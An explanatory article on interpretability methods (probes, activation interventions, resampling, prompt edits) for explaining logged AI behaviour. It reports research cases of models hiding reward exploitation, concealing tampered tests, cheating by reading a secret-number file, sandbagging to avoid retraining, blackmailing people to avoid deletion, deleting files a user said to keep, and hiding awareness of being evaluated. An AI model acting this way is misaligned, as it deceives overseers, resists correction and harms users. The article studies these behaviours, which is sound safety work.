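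A second method gave only limited support to the verbalizer's results. Anthropic built a probe from pairs of prompts, one describing a situation as a test and the other not. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, though both methods clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. Anthropic has more confidence in those transcripts and chose its four published examples from them.

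Anthropic had already used sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools for Claude Opus 4.6, according to that model's card. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 again describes probes that monitor the model's activations for worrying behaviour. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of breaking rules as it did so. The card also includes more detailed measurements of the model's awareness of being evaluated, which the model again did not always mention.

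### How readings compare with written reasoning

The main argument for reading activations is that a model's written reasoning can leave things out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a monitor relying on the text couldn't distinguish a model that recognises a test but never mentions it from one that doesn't recognise it. A model that recognises the test might behave differently in real use.

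An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this argument. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked AI agents to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably do better than agents without one. The hidden motive was known because researchers had trained it into the model, so this is stronger evidence than a case in which nobody knows what the model was doing.

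The same experiment shows why it is useful to be able to choose a layer after the run. The output of an autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, while the output of one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not. An investigator who had stored only the activations from the second layer might have missed the cause. Replaying the logged inputs would let them try another layer.

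Agreement between methods also calls for caution. The LessWrong critique warns that evaluators from the same model family may share assumptions. In Anthropic's analyses, an earlier version of Mythos Preview wrote the explanations and a Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. If Claude models tend to describe certain situations as tests, both steps could make the same mistake. The verbalizer might also infer something from an activation that the model under study never inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, and note that simpler tools such as linear probes probably have less capacity to invent information.

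Exact logs of uneventful calls can help investigators judge how much a reading is worth. Suppose an agent deletes temporary files after a task, and a feature for concealment is active. The investigator can replay other cleanups to find out how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong. If it is active in 80% of real cover-ups and 5% of ordinary cleanups, and one cleanup in 200 is a cover-up, the probability of a cover-up given an active feature is

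(0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 7%

If other evidence had already put the probability of a cover-up at 50%, the same reading would raise it to about 94%. Ordinary logs are enough to estimate the 5% figure, but estimating the 80% figure requires confirmed cover-ups, which are much harder to find.

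## Testing whether an internal state caused the behaviour

A high probe score just before a delete command shows that the activation contained information about the user's ban. To find out whether the model used that information, a researcher has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes. An exact input record provides a known starting point for three such tests.

### Three tests that start from a recorded call

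Suppose again that a coding agent deleted a folder the user had told it to keep.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening on activations during a replay | All the tokens | Chosen activations | Did this internal state make the recorded command more or less likely? |
| Resampling from a recorded prefix | The tokens up to a chosen point | Everything the model writes after it | How likely was the deletion from that point on? |
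| Editing the prompt | The rest of the prompt | One passage, and the whole response | Did this passage affect how often the agent deletes the folder? |

In an intervention, the researcher replays the transcript and overwrites some activations on the way, for example by removing the direction that a probe for the ban reads. The tokens are fixed, so the result is a change in their probabilities:

effect = log p(command | original activations) − log p(command | changed activations)

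If removing the information about the ban raises the probability of the delete command from 20% to 60%, the information had been making the command less likely, with an effect of −1.1 in log probability. If the probability doesn't change, the model may have ignored the ban at that point.

An activation can also influence a command indirectly, by changing the reasoning the model writes first. To test for this, the researcher has to apply the same change while the model generates new text.

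A replay shows the one path that the model took, and resampling shows how likely that path was. The researcher gives the model the recorded tokens up to some point and has it write, say, 50 continuations with the original weights and sampling settings. If 45 of them delete the folder, the outcome was nearly settled by then. If two do, the original run was an unlucky draw. Comparing the rates just before and just after a sentence gives an estimate of that sentence's effect. These estimates are noisy:

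standard error of a rate = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of a rate estimated from 50 continuations is about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 10. Behaviour that occurs in one of 1,000 runs will be absent from 50 new ones about 95% of the time, so failing to reproduce a rare incident isn't a reason to doubt the log.

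Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used resampling to find when a model became likely to cheat. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number with 15 unreliable hints, and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. When its first block of reasoning mentioned cheating, the mention typically came 88% of the way through, which suggests that the idea came late. The team then inserted the words "But maybe we can cheat" after each paragraph and measured the probability the model assigned to them. This probability separated the runs into two groups within the first few paragraphs. About 80% of one group went on to cheat, compared with few of the other. Resampling one run from each group every ten paragraphs supported this split, with the cheating rate staying high in the first run and falling to almost zero by paragraph 30 in the second.

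For a prompt edit, the researcher changes one passage, renders the prompt again with the recorded chat template, and has the model respond from the beginning. Keeping the original reasoning would spoil the test, because the model wrote it after reading the original passage and may refer to it. Prompt edits don't require the weights, so customers of closed models can use them. However, they test how the edited passage affects the behaviour and don't directly test whether an internal state caused it.

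### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning begins

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, combined a probe with an intervention to study whether reasoning models choose an action, in this case calling a tool, before they reason about it. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, collecting responses from a vLLM server and then replaying them to read the activations.

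A linear probe at the last prompt token, before any reasoning, predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The probe's performance dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

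This doesn't yet show that the model had made a decision. Some prompts in these benchmarks list no tools, and others offer only tools that don't fit the request, so a person reading the prompt could often predict the action too. The probe may detect whether a suitable tool is available.

The intervention addresses this more directly. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations at the last prompt token for responses that called a tool, subtracted the average for responses that did not, and added a multiple of the resulting vector v while the model ran:

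h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table gives the share of 100 test prompts on which the strongest push reversed the model's action.

| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
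| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed the size of the activations by a similar amount but caused no reversals. The direction therefore matters, and chance differences between two runs can't explain the reversals.

The experiment shows that this direction influences tool calls, but it is weaker evidence that the state before the reasoning determines them. The team computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but also applied it during generation, so it acted on the reasoning and the final choice too. Showing that the earlier state determines the tool call would require changing activations only at the last prompt token.

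One example also shows that written reasoning may reveal little about what caused an action. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was one for setting the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. The vector caused the call, but a reader of the transcript would see an ordinary, if poor, argument for it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the models often justified a reversed action in this way rather than resisting it.

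### Neurons linked to suspicion of a test

Feng and colleagues, who rebuilt QwQ-32B transcripts by matching token counts, carried out the most detailed intervention on a reasoning model's activations. They wanted to know why models that write "this may be a test" in their reasoning also refuse more requests. They worked with individual neurons, which are the hidden values inside an MLP. QwQ-32B has about 1.77 million neurons, with 27,648 in each of its 64 layers.

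They selected the neurons as follows:

1. QwQ-32B attempted 176 harmful agent tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm, five times each.
2. GPT-5-mini quoted every passage in the reasoning that voiced a suspicion of being tested. The team dropped quotes that it could not find in the text.
3. A replay of each sequence gave every neuron's activation at every token of the reasoning.
4. For each neuron, the team computed d = (mean in sentences with a suspicion − mean in the rest of the reasoning) / pooled standard deviation.
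5. They ranked all neurons by the size of d, ignoring its sign, and took between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top.

A neuron that averages 0.9 in the suspicious sentences and 0.3 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a d of 1.2. The team repeated the procedure on three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using harmful requests from a second benchmark, SorryBench.

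The intervention held each selected neuron at its average activation outside the suspicious sentences, for every token of the prompt and response. The neuron still contributed its usual amount, but its activation could no longer indicate a test. As a control, the team randomly chose the same number of neurons in each layer from outside the 50,000 highest-ranked and held each at its own average.

Without an intervention, the models voiced a suspicion in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, lowered this to at most 1.4%. Fixing the random neurons had little effect. Neurons selected on AgentHarm also lowered the rate on SorryBench, so they were not specific to one set of prompts.

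These results might show only that the neurons help the model put its suspicion into words. To test this, the team replayed the tokens of 262 recorded passages in which QwQ-32B had voiced a suspicion, with and without the intervention. They then compared the scores from a probe that separates test-like from ordinary texts (AUROC 0.814). Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the average score by 4.09, while fixing random neurons lowered it by 0.48. Since the text was identical, the fall must come from the model's internal processing.

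On the prompts alone, before any reasoning, the fall was 1.98, but fixing random neurons also produced a fall of 1.07. More than half of the effect could therefore come from the general disturbance of fixing so many neurons at once. Without the random control, the whole effect would have looked like a loss of evaluation awareness.

### Why the refusals fell as well

Fixing 20,000 neurons also lowered QwQ-32B's refusal rate on SorryBench from 59.7% to 50.4%. The intervention could have done this in three ways. It could have removed the written suspicion of a test, which the model reads before it answers, weakened an unspoken suspicion, or acted directly on whatever makes the model refuse. Because of the third possibility, the drop does not establish that the model refuses partly because it suspects a test.

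Feng and colleagues first looked at runs in which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Refusals also fell in these runs, from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. The model hadn't written about any suspicion in these runs, so removing written suspicion can't explain the fall.

To isolate the direct effect, the team found a refusal direction for each layer. It is the average residual stream at the end of prompts that the model mostly refuses, minus the average for prompts that it mostly answers. Let r be this direction scaled to length 1, and Δ the change that the intervention makes to an MLP's output. A modified intervention removes the part of the change that lies along r:

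Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ) r

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the plain intervention changes the neurons' contribution by Δ = (−3, 2). The modified intervention changes it by (0, 2), which leaves the contribution along r as it was and keeps the rest of the change. Mentions of a test remained rare under the modified intervention, but some of the refusals came back. In one AgentHarm task, a user asked for hateful posts about refugees. Without either intervention, the model suspected a test and refused. Under the plain intervention it published the posts, and under the modified one it refused without mentioning a test.

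The difference in refusals between the two interventions measures the direct effect. The team divided the rest according to whether the original run had mentioned a test.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Share from runs that had mentioned a test | Share from other runs | Share from the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% | 39% | 57% |
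| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% | 47% | 48% |

The missing text thus explains about 4–10% of the fall. This is an upper bound in one respect, because the unspoken suspicion also weakened in the same runs. The estimate is also imprecise, since all three confidence intervals include zero and the one for 5,000 neurons reaches 31%.

The share is small partly because models wrote that they suspected a test in only 108 of 1,320 runs. With 10,000 neurons fixed, and leaving out the direct effect, refusals fell by about 2.8 points in those runs and 2.4 points in the others. These drops are similar, but runs that mention a test would account for a larger share on a benchmark where they were more common.

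The team also cut each of the 108 runs just after the first sentence that mentioned a test and generated three continuations from that exact prefix. The model refused in 95.6% of the continuations, close to the 93.5% of the original runs. Applying the intervention only from that point on lowered the refusal rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. Feng and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because the model refused in almost every continuation anyway, so the intervention's effect may have been too small to change the answer.

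How often the model mentions a test doesn't determine how often it refuses. On AgentHarm, ordinary steering of QwQ-32B away from a general "being evaluated" direction lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1% of runs, and voiced suspicion of being tested from 14.0% to 11.0%. Fixing the activations of 10,000 neurons gave a similar refusal rate, 22.3%, but the model voiced suspicion in only 1.5% of runs.

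Because evaluation awareness overlaps with refusal, steering a model away from awareness may also weaken refusal directly. This is a problem for any study that sees a model behave worse after such steering and concludes that awareness had been making it behave well. In QwQ-32B, about half of the effect came from weakening refusal directly, although only 111 of the 30,000 selected neurons were strongly aligned with the refusal direction. The way the neurons were selected may have contributed to the overlap, since the marked sentences could include a reaction to the suspicion of being evaluated, such as a resolve to respond appropriately.

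### Explaining why DeepSeek R1 concealed a tampered test

Singh and colleagues worked without access to activations. They wanted to find out whether a suspicious action came from a bad motive or from something harmless, such as confusion, an aim they call model incrimination. They read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, tested these by editing prompts, and checked the results with other methods. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, presents a similar approach with six test environments.

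In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek R1 had to answer maths questions and then state whether it had noticed anything suspicious. Its files included a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of the same model. According to the note, the earlier instance had secretly replaced the real questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered that it had seen nothing suspicious.

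R1 may have concealed the tampering because it objected to weapons. Its reasoning suggested another explanation, since R1 often argued that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. To distinguish between these explanations, the team changed the author to a whistleblowing developer and kept the reason for the tampering the same. R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

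R1 might have trusted a note from itself more than one from the developer. The team checked how often R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and found similar rates for notes from the earlier instance (12.2%) and from the developer (16.6%), which counts against this explanation.

They then tested the reasoning itself by resampling. They generated new text from just before R1 first mentioned who had written the note, and rejected every sentence on that subject until the model wrote something else. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. R1's written reasoning about who wrote the note therefore affected concealment, but removing it had only about a third of the effect of changing the note's author. The rest could come from information that R1 used without writing it down, sentences that the filter missed, or other differences between the two prompts.

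Resampling individual sentences gave weaker evidence. In a run that ended in concealment, the sentence "However, the previous instance already did the tampering" raised the concealment rate by 20.7 points. With 50 samples on each side, that increase is only about two standard errors, and the team chose the sentence because it scored highest among many. They examined two runs this way and acknowledge the limitation.

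The conclusion that R1 wanted to be consistent with itself is plausible but depends on the note's wording. Concealment dropped considerably when the team removed the closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this".

In other cases, a prompt edit can mislead. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented the secret-number task as a serious assessment, and in 56.5% when it presented the task as a casual game. But the casual wording also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and made the measured effect smaller. Researchers could see this problem by reading the reasoning the model produced after the edit, but not from the cheating rates alone.

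### Do activation readings help to predict the results?

Since Singh and colleagues used no internal tools, their cases can't show whether such tools would have added anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this on a large scale. Their automated system, CHIVE, comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
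2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 prompt edits, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each.
4. An independent judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The team doesn't treat the explanations as correct, because a language model wrote them. The measured effect of each edit is more reliable, and it gives a known answer to the question of whether that edit would change the behaviour.

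They put such questions to agents, using Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also make five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held for two models under study, three families of predicting models and many attempts to make better use of the tools.

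The readings sometimes helped. In one case, a model had made a coding error with a random-number function, and the natural language autoencoder described the function as generating an integer between "min and max". This helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused the error. But other readings left out the relevant information or were misleading. Most readings described the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but they almost never described how the two were connected.

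This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to explain a decision by reading a replay, especially since it comes from people who helped develop some of these tools. But the comparison covered only tools that read activations without changing them, so it didn't include interventions like Feng and colleagues'. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as fooling a grader, more clearly, though they don't find the result encouraging for harder cases.

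Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating claims that an internal state caused a behaviour as suggestive until an experiment supports them, and they also apply this to Anthropic's own system cards. If a card reports that a model regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate, readers will probably infer that the model would not have got around the check otherwise, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues add that readings taken after an action may reflect a memory of deception, which could look very different from an intention to deceive.

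In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for finding a hidden behaviour rather than explaining a visible one. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit to these habits. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit.

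| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model that starts many different texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Helper model that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes the beginnings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore needed no access to activations, though tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

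Some gains were much larger than the average. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the tools that had no access to activations, it noticed in 15. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues warn in *Pando* that an internal tool may appear to succeed when plain prompting would have revealed the same behaviour, so it is essential to compare internal tools with methods that don't use activations.

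Part of the difficulty was how the agent used the tools. For a model that wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same readings. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, artificial habits may also be easier to find in activations than naturally acquired ones, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of the model.

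For a logged incident, these comparisons suggest starting with reading the transcript and editing the prompt, which take little effort and have the best record. Analysing the activations can then suggest hypotheses that the text does not, and interventions can test them.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose a researcher holds some neurons' activations fixed during resampling and the agent stops deleting the folder. The neurons affect the deletion, but several questions remain.

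An intervention may change the behaviour through a side effect. A large enough disturbance can stop almost any complex behaviour, so stopping it doesn't show that the internal state caused it. Comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size helps to rule this out, as does checking that the model keeps its other abilities. Feng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's scores in science, maths and following instructions did not fall much, though they tested at most 100 questions from each benchmark with two random seeds. An intervention can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

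An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because a backup mechanism may have produced the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses if it recognises either a dangerous request or a test. If both apply, removing one leaves the refusal in place, and a researcher who tries each separately will conclude that neither matters. Singh and colleagues found this pattern with prompt edits. When asked to improve a funding email for a company whose product helped to persecute a minority in Myanmar, Kimi K2.5 often warned the investors. Editing the prompt to move the company to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same edit lowered it from 19% to 3%. One part of a network may likewise produce a behaviour when another is disabled, so it is worth changing suspected causes together as well as one at a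 time.

Several explanations can also pass the same test. Fixing 5,000, 10,000 or 30,000 neurons all but eliminated QwQ-32B's mentions of a test, so success can't show that any one of these sets is the mechanism. Two explanations may also differ in content. Imagine that a model represents "this is a test" and "this request is harmful" separately, but that both are active in every recorded transcript. Each of these rules would then fit the data:

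refuse if the request looks like a test

refuse if the request looks harmful

An intervention that weakens both representations will reduce refusals under either rule, and more transcripts of the same kind won't help distinguish the rules. The researcher needs either harmless tests and harmful requests that don't look like tests, or an intervention that changes only one of the representations. Feng and colleagues attempted such an intervention with the refusal direction, but their result depends on a single direction at each layer, and they note that refusal may involve others.

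The last step, inferring a motive from a mechanism, requires evidence from more than one call. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. Either self-preservation or confusion could explain this. The model's reasoning showed a lot of confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, and when Singh and colleagues clarified this, the rate fell to 4.2%. But the clarifications might also have worked as an instruction to do well, which even a model that wanted to be deployed could follow. A simpler clarification, that the goal was to measure the model's full ability, left the rate at 34.9%.

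A well-known case of blackmail raises the same difficulty. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The post also cites separate work in which sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on blackmail. Neither result rules out a self-preservation motive, since the instruction may have activated one that was already there, but both weaken the case for the most alarming interpretation.

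A claimed motive should predict what the model does in untested situations. Kimi K2.5's warnings about the surveillance company looked like a moral objection, which should not depend on who receives the email. When Singh and colleagues changed only the recipient, the model gave a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. The model seems to have been protecting people with money at stake more than exposing a wrong, and neither the original transcript nor its activations would have been enough to distinguish these motives.
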